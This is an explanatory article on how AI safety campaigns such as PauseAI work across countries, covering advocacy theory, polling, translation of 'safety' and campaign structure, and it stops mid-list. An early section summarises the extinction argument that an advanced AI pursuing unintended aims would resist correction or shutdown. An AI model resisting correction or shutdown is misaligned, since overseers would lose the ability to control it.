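# Cross-border advocacy on AI safety: how campaigns adapt their message and link national groups

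## How campaigns cross borders

Cross-border advocacy on AI safety is the work of groups that campaign in several countries at once to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Campaigners live in many more countries, and most have no vote, court or regulator with authority over these companies. Public campaigning of this kind dates mainly from 2023. It resembles older movements on human rights, landmines and nuclear weapons, and most of the concepts that help explain it come from research on those movements.

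### What the campaigners fear and what they ask for

The central fear is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Engineers train a frontier model on enormous amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand how it works. Several companies say openly that they are aiming to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system pursued aims its makers had not intended, it would have a reason to resist correction, since it could not achieve those aims if it were switched off, and people might be unable to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the starkest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Many campaigners make the weaker claim that the risk is high enough to justify precaution. Critics dispute each step of the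 argument, and some computer scientists doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence.

The best-known demand is to pause the development of more capable frontier AI until agreed safety conditions are met. Other campaigns ask for red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that an international agreement would ban, or for national laws that make companies test their models and hold them liable for any damage.

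Present-day harms are the damage AI already does, such as lost jobs, surveillance, discrimination and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video of real people). They differ from extinction risk in scale and in how people can respond. A journalist can interview the victim of a deepfake, a lawyer can sue, and a parliament can amend the law after the first cases. None of this would be possible after extinction, so a law to prevent it would have to work the first time. The two also need different remedies. A ban on deepfake pornography would not restrict the training of frontier models, and a pause in that training would not fix a biased hiring program already on the market.

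The two concerns have often competed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, four researchers known for their criticism of large language models, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and neglected the harm identifiable companies were already doing to people. They agreed that AI needed regulation but disagreed with the letter about which dangers should take priority and who was responsible for them.

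### The boomerang pattern

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998) is the standard account of how activists work across borders. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito call it a foundational reference point in *Building and Sustaining the Ecosystem of Transnational Advocacy*. The book is about transnational advocacy networks, which are groups in several countries that share values and information and press for the same cause. Its best-known idea is the boomerang pattern, in which national activists who make no progress with their own government turn to allies abroad, who then press that government from outside.

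One of their main cases is Argentina under the military junta that seized power in 1976. The junta's security forces abducted and secretly killed thousands of people.

1. Relatives of the disappeared went to the courts and the ministries, which turned them away.
2. They and Argentine human-rights groups passed names and testimony to organisations abroad. Amnesty International sent a mission in late 1976 and published a report the next year.
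3. Foreign groups and Argentine exiles took the evidence to governments with something to withhold. The United States cut military aid, and in 1978 it held up export financing for a large hydroelectric project.
4. The junta needed the money. It agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights inspect the country, and the commission came in 1979.

Disappearances had fallen steeply by then. Keck and Sikkink credit the pressure with a good part of the fall, but another possible explanation is that the junta had already killed most of the people it meant to kill. A single case cannot settle which explanation is right, and the wider statistical evidence is mixed. *The path of the boomerang*, which examines how human-rights organisations' campaigns and third-party pressure work together, reports that some recent empirical research finds outside pressure can make a government's conduct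 worse.

The pattern fits poorly when the target is a private company in a powerful state. A campaigner in Nairobi or London is seldom shut out by her own government, as the Argentine families were, but that government may lack authority over a laboratory in California. Foreign pressure is also harder to apply. In 1978 a strong state could withhold a loan from the weaker state that held the prisoners, whereas the frontier AI companies are based in the strong states. Few governments can withhold anything that Washington or Beijing badly needs. The exceptions include the European Union, which controls access to a large market, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, the firm whose machines print the most advanced chips.

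Companies can give way to cross-border campaigns. In 1974 the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a pamphlet on the selling of powdered baby milk in poor countries, where mothers often had to mix it with dirty water. A Swiss group translated it under a blunter title, *Nestlé Kills Babies*, and Nestlé sued for libel. The company won in 1976, but the judge imposed only small fines and told it to rethink its advertising. Campaigners then organized a consumer boycott, and in 1981 governments adopted a marketing code through the World Health Organization. Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984.

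An AI campaign could try the same route, but changing one company's behaviour might achieve less than it did in the baby-milk campaign. If Nestlé stopped handing out free samples, some infants would be safer whatever its competitors did, but if one AI company stops training larger models and a rival carries on, the risk of extinction may hardly change. This strengthens the race argument, which holds that if one country slows AI development, a rival will win. It also pushes campaigners towards agreements among states, which are the hardest result to achieve through the boomerang strategy.

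Part of the boomerang pattern still applies to AI campaigns. Keck and Sikkink describe accountability politics, in which activists hold a powerful body to its own declared principles. AI companies are unusually exposed to this because the heads of several of them have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The pattern can also run in reverse. *Inverting the Boomerang* (Pallas, 2017) examines campaigns in which organisations in rich countries recruit partners in poorer ones to gain influence over targets in the rich world. An international AI group that looks for members in India or Kenya may be doing something similar, which raises the question of who controls the campaign.

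### Bodily harm and the short chain of blame

Keck and Sikkink also concluded that networks did best on issues of legal equality of opportunity and of bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short, clear causal chain linked the harm to someone responsible. Torture is the model case because a particular officer harms a particular prisoner. Poverty kills far more people, but its causes include trade, debt and history, and no particular person is responsible. Skilled campaigners therefore look for the part of a large problem that someone caused deliberately.

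AI extinction risk passes only half of this test. The harm is bodily and could not be larger, but it threatens everyone and has hurt nobody yet, so campaigns have no vulnerable group to photograph. The causal chain is also long. A company trains a model, the model turns out more capable than its makers understood, it pursues an aim nobody chose, people fail to stop it, and people die. An informed opponent can dispute any of those links. No executive wants the outcome, and responsibility is spread across developers, investors, chip makers and the governments that encouraged them.

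Campaigns can point to a victim and a cause far more easily for present-day harms than for extinction. When classmates make a fake nude of a schoolgirl, the victim is identifiable and the causal chain is short. Every AI safety campaign is therefore always tempted to lead with visible harms and to bring in extinction later, or never.

Some weapons campaigns do not fit the theory. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had put them into general use. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) describes a similar case, the campaign against killer robots (now called Stop Killer Robots), which began in 2013 with no identifiable victims, no simple message and no state willing to sponsor it. The paper attributes the campaign mainly to the organisations and people behind it rather than to the issue. Disarmament organisations had spent years building expertise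 and working relationships, a small set of professionals moved among them from one campaign to the next, and both groups and individuals wanted to be first on a new subject. This may explain how an unpromising cause gets a campaign, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen warn that such competition can produce campaigns without the money or political support to succeed.

### Framing

A frame is a campaign's account of what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three tasks in a 1988 article, and *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviewed the research that followed. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who is to blame. Prognostic framing offers a remedy, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act, which matters because someone can accept the diagnosis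 and the remedy and still do nothing.

Groups can agree on a problem and still disagree about who or what is to blame. American peace groups in the 1980s all feared nuclear war, but Benford found them bitterly divided over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both superpowers. With AI companies in place of the defence industry, the list would apply to AI with few other changes. The choice matters because, as Benford and Snow report, a movement's diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies it can reasonably propose. A group that blames reckless executives will ask for liability and regulation, while a group that blames a race between great powers can hardly ask for less than a treaty.

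People can also blame one institution and be angry at another. Benford and Snow cite a survey by Klandermans and colleagues in which Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government, or at politics in general. This could even be useful for a national group whose real target is abroad, because its supporters may blame a company in San Francisco but can visit only their own member of parliament.

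In the nuclear case, Benford also identified four kinds of reason that activists gave for taking part: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and action was a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed that action could work, and they compensated by appealing to duty. AI campaigners who say that everyone may die, and soon, are making the strongest possible claims of severity and urgency and can expect the same problem. The finding comes from one movement in one country, and Benford and Snow call for research on the conditions that affect which reasons activists adopt.

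Whether a frame persuades outsiders depends on what Snow and Benford call resonance. In their 1988 article, they tie resonance to whether the claim fits evidence the audience accepts, matches people's own experience, and agrees with stories their culture already tells. Nothing in anyone's experience resembles extinction by AI, but there are stories about it, mostly science fiction, and these may help an audience picture the danger or dismiss it.

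A campaign's opponents also try to frame it. Benford and Snow describe how Chinese students in 1989 expected the state to call their democracy movement counter-revolutionary turmoil, so they asked for reform and chose tactics that drew on traditional Chinese stories of devotion to the community and self-sacrifice. A foreign organisation would have struggled to tailor the message this way from a distance.

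### Vernacularisation and its dilemma

In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), Sally Engle Merry, an anthropologist of law, calls this sort of recasting vernacularisation, which means putting an international idea into local language, institutions and concerns. She calls the people who do it translators, and they work between international meetings and local communities. She places their work on a scale from replication, which keeps the imported idea largely intact but presents it in local terms, to hybridisation, which merges it with an existing institution.

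Merry and Stern give a clear example in *The Female Inheritance Movement in Hong Kong* (2005). In 1994 women from the rural New Territories, whom customary law barred from inheriting land, protested outside the legislature. They wore farm women's wide hats and sang folk laments with new words about injustice. Many had begun with a grievance against a particular relative, such as an uncle or brother who had taken the house. Women's groups and sympathetic politicians helped turn these family stories into a claim about sex discrimination, which lawmakers could act on, and the law changed that year. The protests also expressed an international idea in local terms.

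Merry argued that people accept an idea only when it comes in familiar terms, but making it more familiar may weaken its challenge to existing power structures, and without that challenge it changes nothing. *Vernacularization on the Ground* (2009), Levitt and Merry's study of women's organisations in Peru, China, India and the United States, calls this the resonance dilemma. Translators face a personal version of it because they need the trust of both foreign funders and neighbours, and each side can suspect them of working for the other.

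AI campaigners face the same dilemma. In a country where people worry about work, a campaigner who talks about jobs may get a hearing but end up with a retraining scheme that leaves frontier development unchanged. If she insists on extinction and a pause instead, she may get no hearing. Human-rights groups could accept a good deal of local variation, because a shelter in one city helps women there whatever happens elsewhere. A pause needs several powerful states to accept compatible terms, so a demand that changes from country to country harms an AI campaign more.

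### Who sets the demand

A campaign's structure partly determines how much its demand can change from country to country. The cases fall into four forms, though real organisations mix them.

| Form | How it works | Who sets the demand | Who may change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federation | Self-governing national groups share one name and a common charter | The founders or a central body, through the charter | The federation, by its own procedure; one chapter cannot do so alone |
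| Coalition | Independent organisations join a campaign but keep their own names and other work | The founding members or a steering group | The steering group or the members jointly; a member who disagrees can leave |
| Branch model | One organisation places its own staff in several countries | The leadership | The leadership, whenever it likes |
| Sign-on statement | Drafters publish a text and collect signatures | The drafters | In practice nobody, once people have signed |

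PauseAI is the federation among the AI campaigns, and its recognised national and local units are called chapters. ControlAI, which began in Britain, follows the branch model. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition.

Wendy Wong's *Internal Affairs* (2012) compared human-rights organisations and argued that they have the most influence when they keep tight central control over what they stand for and let national groups choose how to pursue it. Amnesty International was her leading example. If she is right, a federation with a strict charter and flexible tactics has an advantage, but a chapter that feels it cannot make the common demand at home has to break the charter or stay quiet.

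Broad coalitions take the most work at the start, when members have to agree on objectives and build a central office. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that this work gets easier as routines settle and trust grows, which is one reason the same disarmament groups keep forming new coalitions with one another. The branch model avoids this bargaining, but its branches have less local standing because their staff answer to a head office that may be abroad.

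Agreeing on the words of a sign-on statement can be slow, even though it seems the easiest form of cooperation. Nylen (2021), in *Targeting Drones*, studied activists against armed drones through 300 campaign documents, 38 interviews and fieldwork. The network never settled on one frame, as some groups wanted to ban the weapon while others asked only that governments use it lawfully. When an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020, a coordinator immediately tried to arrange a short joint statement. Several organisations wanted to call the strike illegal. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International hesitated over the word, and then refused a compromise under which the groups would reissue their old statements. More than a month later, the groups still had no joint text.

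Smaller organisations also had some power in that network. In what Nylen calls "inverse vetting", groups with less money and a weaker geographical position lend legitimacy to a powerful group's frame by agreeing to work with it, or withhold legitimacy by declining. Her study covers activists in Pakistan, where American drones had killed people. Their choice of partners affected how far the whole network could keep to a single message.

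## What different publics think of AI risk, and what the words mean

Trust in AI varies widely between countries. For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the public-relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. In China 87% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Respondents answered the question "How much do you trust the below technology?" on a nine-point scale. Edelman counted the top four points as trust, so the figures include people who were one step above the middle as well as those with complete trust. When asked about the growing use of AI, 54% of respondents in China said they embraced it and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it.

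Larger surveys find worry in most places, and more of it in rich countries. Across the 25 countries that Pew Research Center (2025) polled in spring 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. In the United States, the share who are more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026). The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control was one of the most common fears in that poll, alongside job losses and misuse. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Nigerians were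 the most hopeful, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Neither the Pew nor the Public First survey covered China.

Wealth does not explain all the differences in opinion. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a split among rich countries, and Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports similar results from another nine-country survey. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, against 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral answer or none when asked about AI's merits, so campaigners there will meet many undecided people. Social Europe also concludes that these publics want rules rather than bans, which is a problem for anyone asking for a pause, because many listeners will hear that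 as a ban.

Rankings like these depend heavily on the question. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) ranks 33 countries and territories by how much risk people perceive in AI, and Italy is near the bottom at 13%. But in Pew's survey, about half of Italians were more concerned than excited, one of the survey's highest figures. India ties with the United States for first in GlobeScan's ranking, at 40%, yet it was among the most hopeful countries in Public First's poll. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* gives some general reasons for such discrepancies, including that attitudes to AI have several parts and that the meaning of "AI" keeps shifting.

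Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* indexes 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, but few of them mention extinction. The group of questions on concern about extinction covers one country, the group on perceived extinction risk covers two, and a broader group on extinction or catastrophe covers ten. A campaigner can therefore find out fairly easily whether people in a given country like AI, but may have to commission a poll to learn whether they think it could cause human extinction.

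### Trust and fear in the same person

The Indian results need not contradict each other, because someone can expect large benefits from AI and still see danger in it. Trust and fear are often about different things. A person who says she trusts AI may mean that her translation app works, or that she expects her government to regulate AI companies effectively. She can still fear a catastrophe caused by systems that nobody has built yet.

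In Edelman's Chinese sample, 87% trusted AI, but when asked to choose between two statements, 39% said business leaders were not fully honest with employees about job cuts from AI. At least 26% must therefore have held both views. Among the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, 36% expected generative AI to leave people like them behind. That is well below the 65% for the same group in the United States, but still a large share for the most trusting country.

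In Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), an edition of its 32-country AI survey, people under 35 are the age group most likely to be nervous about AI and also the most likely to be excited. On average, 52% are nervous and 56% are excited, so some must be both. Pew's question has people compare the two feelings, so someone with strong hopes and fears gives the same answer ("equally") as someone with hardly any of either.

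*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. Each person rated 15 statements about what AI might do in the next decade, drawn at random from a list of 71, on how likely they were, how risky and how beneficial they would be for that person, and how good or bad they were overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the Chinese participants' average ratings were 3.5 for risk, 21.5 for benefit and about +20 for overall value. The German participants' averages were 18.4 for risk, 7.1 for benefit and about −12 for overall value.

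More surprisingly, the two groups weighed risk and benefit differently when judging AI overall. In a regression (a statistical model of how much each rating contributes to the overall verdict), benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the Germans, with coefficients of 0.715 and −0.337. The two counted almost equally for the Chinese participants, at 0.484 and −0.463. The Chinese group saw less risk in AI, but the risk they did see affected their verdict at least as much as it did for the Germans. If that held for the whole country, campaigners in China would struggle to convince people that a danger exists, but people would take it seriously once convinced.

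The sample is far too weak to establish that. The researchers recruited through personal networks (one Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family), and half of each group was under 30. Each person saw only 15 statements, so roughly a dozen people per country rated each one. The German group rated the statement that AI would increase social justice as the riskiest, and it is hard to believe that Germans in general would agree. Scores for single statements deserve almost no attention, but the broad averages deserve some because they agree with larger surveys.

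Brauner and colleagues also cite a study by Sindermann and colleagues (2022), which measured acceptance and fear of AI on separate scales. Chinese participants accepted AI more than German participants did, but the study did not confirm a difference in fear. Campaigners could therefore be badly wrong if they infer from the 87% figure that nobody in China is afraid of AI.

Other evidence from China is mixed. South China Morning Post (2026) reports a University College London survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents in China worried that AI would make it harder to find a job. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* urges caution about such numbers, since optimism and fear can look the same from outside among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who rushes to learn AI tools because she fears losing her job will look like an enthusiast in most polls. Politics may also affect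 the answers, since people may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Edelman did not ask its Chinese respondents about their political leaning or whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI, and nobody knows how much of the 87% reflects this hesitation.

The order of people's worries can also change with the question. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports on students at leading Chinese universities in 2024. Existential risk came third among their worries about AI, but when they were asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. A campaign could mislead people by quoting only one of these results. The students were also optimistic about AI, and 85% wanted the government to regulate it.

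### Belief without priority

Americans show a different mismatch, between expecting extinction from AI and treating AI as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. That leaves only about 2% who both expected extinction and prioritized AI, so most voters who prioritize AI seem to have other reasons.

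This is a harder problem for campaigners than disbelief. Some respondents may have called extinction "likely" to express a general pessimism about the world. Others may believe it and think nobody can do anything, as Benford's work on the nuclear movement would predict. A poll cannot separate the two groups. Concern is similarly weak in Britain, where the research group Rethink Priorities found that the public worried substantially less about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change.

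### What people want governments to do

The best cross-national evidence on policy comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries through an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and education. On average, respondents in every country agreed that AI "requires regulation", and agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States. A public with high trust in AI can evidently still support regulation, though Chinese respondents may be thinking of the state steering the industry rather than restricting it.

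The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature changed people's choices. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter of that size.

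| Country | Trust AI (Edelman) | Perceive risk in AI (GlobeScan) | Preference for safety over innovation (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Preferred level of rules (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 67% | 23% | Moderate | International |
| China | 87% | 13% | Not statistically significant | National |
| Germany | 39% | 24% | Strong | International |
| India | Not surveyed | 40% | Weak | International |
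| South Africa | Not surveyed | 39% | Moderate | International |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | Strong | International |
| United States | 32% | 40% | Strong | No clear preference |

The last column is discouraging for advocates of a pause, because the two publics that did not prefer international rules are those of the United States and China, the countries whose participation matters most to a pause. The race argument may be part of the reason. In a separate Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 43% said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

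The experiment is also weaker evidence about attitudes to extinction risk than its word "safety" might suggest. Respondents judged rules for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a short passage on the benefits and risks of each. Someone who chose safety may have wanted protection from a biased police camera. The preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for the other two, perhaps because people see that an enemy's weapons can cross borders. A campaign for a treaty might benefit from describing frontier AI in similar terms, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not test that.

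### Experiments on the message

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present-day harms, which was much higher throughout.

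This is good evidence against one version of the complaint that Gebru and her colleagues made in 2023, that talk of extinction distracts from harm already under way. Readers can worry about both at once, but such talk could still distract governments. A parliament has limited time, and a minister who has just announced a summit on extinction risk may feel that she has dealt with AI.

Hoes and Gilardi compared broad kinds of headline, not the narrower choices that campaigners argue over, such as whether to lead with national security or with children. Both countries in their study are English-speaking, so the result also doesn't show how well a warning works in translation. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment covered more than one language, but it compared policies, not warnings. Campaigners in Jakarta or São Paulo can't use either study to decide which warning to use.

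*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by researchers at the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, accepts that the catastrophic risks are real but argues that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people. It recommends leading with everyday harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships and mental health. Jain's figures fit the claim about extinction warnings rather well. Lundgren and Tallberg offer some support for the recommendation, since people who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. But that is a correlation, and such people may differ from others in many ways.

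The weak point is the step from concern to demand. PauseAI's jobs campaign depends on people who are worried about their jobs going on to support a pause, but they may settle for retraining, which is the resonance dilemma again. An experiment could test this step by giving people a message about jobs and then asking whether they support a pause. It would need to ask them again some weeks later, because small shifts in a survey often fade.

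*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured how the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 rated the risk and its priority, on arrival and again at the end. This survey cannot settle the matter either, because people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are unusual, and all of them heard the same talk.

The use of AI that people fear most may differ by country. Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. They could predict differences in fear between countries from which human qualities people there think a job needs and how far they think AI could have those qualities. A story about an AI judge may therefore alarm people in one country but not in another. The researchers advise against using one style of communication for everyone.

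The speaker may matter as much as the example. Edelman asked whom people trust to tell the truth about generative AI. In the United States, 68% trusted "someone like me", 53% trusted scientists or AI researchers, and 27% trusted chief executives. In China the figures were 87%, 87% and 83%. An American campaign may lose some credibility by relying on eminent scientists rather than ordinary members, whereas Chinese respondents trusted scientists and "someone like me" equally. But the question was about generative AI in general, and people may defer more to experts on a technical subject like loss of control.

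### "AI safety" in French, German and Chinese

English speakers in this field usually separate safety (as in "AI safety"), which is about accidents and systems that go wrong by themselves, from security (as in "national security"), which is about attackers and enemies. French, German and Chinese each have a common word that covers both.

The European Union's AI Act has equal legal force in all the EU's official languages, so its wording can be compared fairly across them. Article 1 of the English text promises a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 2 leaves national security to the member states. German uses *Sicherheit* for both "safety" and "security", and French uses *sécurité* for both. Lawyers will not confuse the two meanings, because the exemption specifies "national" security. But a German campaigner who asks for more *KI-Sicherheit* ("AI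 safety") is using a word that also appears in the law's biggest exemption and in the name of the federal cybersecurity agency. Some German speakers keep the English phrase "AI safety" to avoid this, though it sounds foreign.

French has a second word, *sûreté*, but it does not consistently separate safety from security because its meaning varies by industry. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means preventing accidents, and *sécurité* is the wider term that also covers sabotage. In aviation the meanings are roughly reversed, with *sécurité* used for accidents and *sûreté* for hijackers and bombs. Official names for AI bodies use *sécurité*. The French name of the Canadian AI Safety Institute is the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*. France's institute, founded in 2025, also has *sécurité* in its name, and one of the two bodies that steer it is the government's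 secretariat for defence and national security.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said it would focus on serious risks such as crime and threats to national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. English-speaking campaigners inferred a lot from the new word. The literal French translation of both names is *Institut de sécurité de l'IA*, so a French reader would need an explanation to notice the change.

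The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so *rengong zhineng anquan* can be translated as either "AI safety" or "AI security". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the title of a 2018 white paper containing the phrase as "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper". In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a framework with the same phrase in its title, and the official English version is called the "AI Safety Governance Framework". The committee's own name also contains *anquan*, translated there as "cybersecurity". Chinese officials also use the word for the security of data, online content and the political system, so a Chinese official and a British campaigner could both sign a statement supporting "AI safety" and want quite different things.

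This also affects the surveys. In their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked about "people's safety against AI harms". The most literal Chinese for "people's safety" is *renmin anquan*, a stock phrase in Xi Jinping's national-security doctrine that is usually translated as "people's security". A translator can avoid it with plainer wording, and the words "against AI harms" help. A second translator usually checks a questionnaire by putting it back into English, but this may miss the problem, because "safety" is a correct translation of *anquan* even if respondents were thinking of public order. A better check is to ask a few people in each country to explain the question in their own words.

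Campaigners can replace "AI safety" with a slogan that names the danger, such as "people losing control of AI systems". The phrase is longer, but French, German and Chinese all have ordinary words for it.

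## PauseAI: one demand, many national groups

PauseAI is a federation of mostly volunteer groups that campaign for a worldwide pause in frontier AI development. Its name describes the remedy rather than the danger and is easy to translate. The French chapter is called Pause IA. Joep Meindertsma founded the organisation in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold. Its first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

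Most national groups began with one or two people who handed out leaflets, wrote to politicians and joined a weekly call. Some groups ended when those people got busy or moved away. In May 2024, before an AI summit in Seoul, the groups held their first large coordinated protest. PauseAI counted 12 countries in a post reproduced in ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024), but now says 13. By mid-2026 it had more than fifteen national groups by its own count, and Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* put the number of countries at 17 that autumn. These counts are a poor guide to size. The French group has more than a hundred paying members, but most national groups run entirely on volunteers.

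The central organisation, PauseAI Global, is a Dutch foundation that dates from February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. Until late 2025, about twenty people shaped its direction, though attendance varied from meeting to meeting. Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who had built the French chapter, then became chief executive with a small paid team. Meindertsma now chairs the board.

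Most of the figures on PauseAI's work come from the group itself, which published many of them in June 2026 while asking for donations. Journalists have independently described its protests, but few outsiders have checked its counts of emails, meetings and members.

### What the charter fixes

The Federation Charter of 26 March (PauseAI, 2026) sets out the terms of membership and sorts groups into tiers. A Local Group is an informal gathering in a city or country, and it needs approval from the national lead or PauseAI's organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the website. A Chapter is a formally recognised unit that has shown it can run sustained campaigns, keep a core team together and uphold the federation's standards. It gets more support than a Local Group and carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

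Each chapter adopts the same foundational documents: core values, a mission statement, PauseAI's public positions, guidance on messaging and a code of conduct. A chapter may add to these documents but not contradict them. On Merry's scale, this allows replication and rules out most hybridisation.

In practice, national chapters add many other demands to the call for a pause. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British chapter's own review, describes a campaign for a law on AI developers' liability and proposed amendments to a cyber-security bill. The French chapter collected safety pledges from candidates in municipal elections, and the German chapter has asked its government to support red lines. Someone who wants a pause can consistently support all of these.

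PauseAI Global licenses its name to the chapters and can revoke the licence. Every member signs the code of conduct. Local groups pass media requests to their national team, which sends important or national ones on to the communications director at PauseAI Global. These rules keep the message consistent, but each referral takes time and moves the decision further from the audience, when a journalist in Prague or Bucharest wants a quick answer from someone who knows the country.

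The licence is the strongest of these controls, but a chapter that lost it could keep its members and money and continue under another name. PauseAI Global also wants to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, but it had not finished taking them over by mid-2026. It had paid all of PauseAI UK's costs, but it now expects chapters to raise their own money, which weakens its control because self-funded chapters have less to lose by disagreeing with it.

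Even the central demand has more than one version. PauseAI asks supporters to sign a statement calling for a treaty that would stop developers from training the most capable systems "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from an earlier version because some people thought it implied that researchers would soon know how to do this. But under the charter, the pause would last until there are binding international safety standards. Governments could agree on standards years before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence safely, so the charter's pause could be much shorter.

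PauseAI UK has a more detailed plan than either. Under the plan, an international agency would decide when developers may build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman AI. Once researchers had solved the safety problem, the agency would control any such AI before its release and could use it to enforce the agreement. Someone who joins a march for a "pause" may not expect the plan to give an international body so much power.

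### Two coordinated campaigns

PauseAI ran its first federation-wide campaign around the AI summit in India in February 2026, asking supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers. By its own count, twelve chapters took part, and supporters added thousands of signatures and sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. PauseAI called this a successful test of its infrastructure, which seems fair, since the chapters all did the same thing at the same time. But PauseAI did not report any change in what a government said or did at the summit.

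Before 2026 PauseAI could not track how many people took part in a campaign. It now has Activoice, a tool that lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Each chapter chooses its own targets. PauseAI argues that politicians pay little attention to how such messages are written and more to what they show about voters. It says a politician should notice people who have taken the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say, but Activoice removes most of that effort. A thousand emails that took a minute each show that a thousand people agree, but they are weak evidence that any of them will remember the issue at an election.

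The second campaign has the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job". It starts from a present-day harm and uses the words "not just" to lead towards extinction. The French chapter's version was the most developed:

- It ran a public survey, which the newspaper *Le Monde* reported, and published an opinion piece in *Le Nouvel Obs*.
- It held demonstrations in three cities at once.
- It recruited six partner organisations and collected more than seventy testimonies.
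- It estimates that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers.

Anyone can check the press coverage, but the chapter itself reported the other figures. The email total is modest, since 1,000 messages spread evenly over the 577 members of the National Assembly would have been about two each.

The two campaigns divide the work between centre and chapters differently. For the India summit, PauseAI needed every group to do much the same thing in the same few weeks. The jobs campaign has a common slogan, but each chapter can find its own testimonies, partners and newspapers. This is closer to the arrangement Wong recommends, and it produced more that a French audience would recognise as French. It also puts the common demand at greater risk, and the French figures do not show how many partners or participants went on to support a pause.

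### From a letter in Tasmania to a treaty

PauseAI wants a treaty, and most of its chapters are in countries that do not build frontier AI. Fournes argues that every government can act within its own borders and press the United States to join. For a volunteer in Australia, this involves a long sequence of events:

1. The volunteer gets a meeting with a member of parliament.
2. The member is convinced and acts on it.
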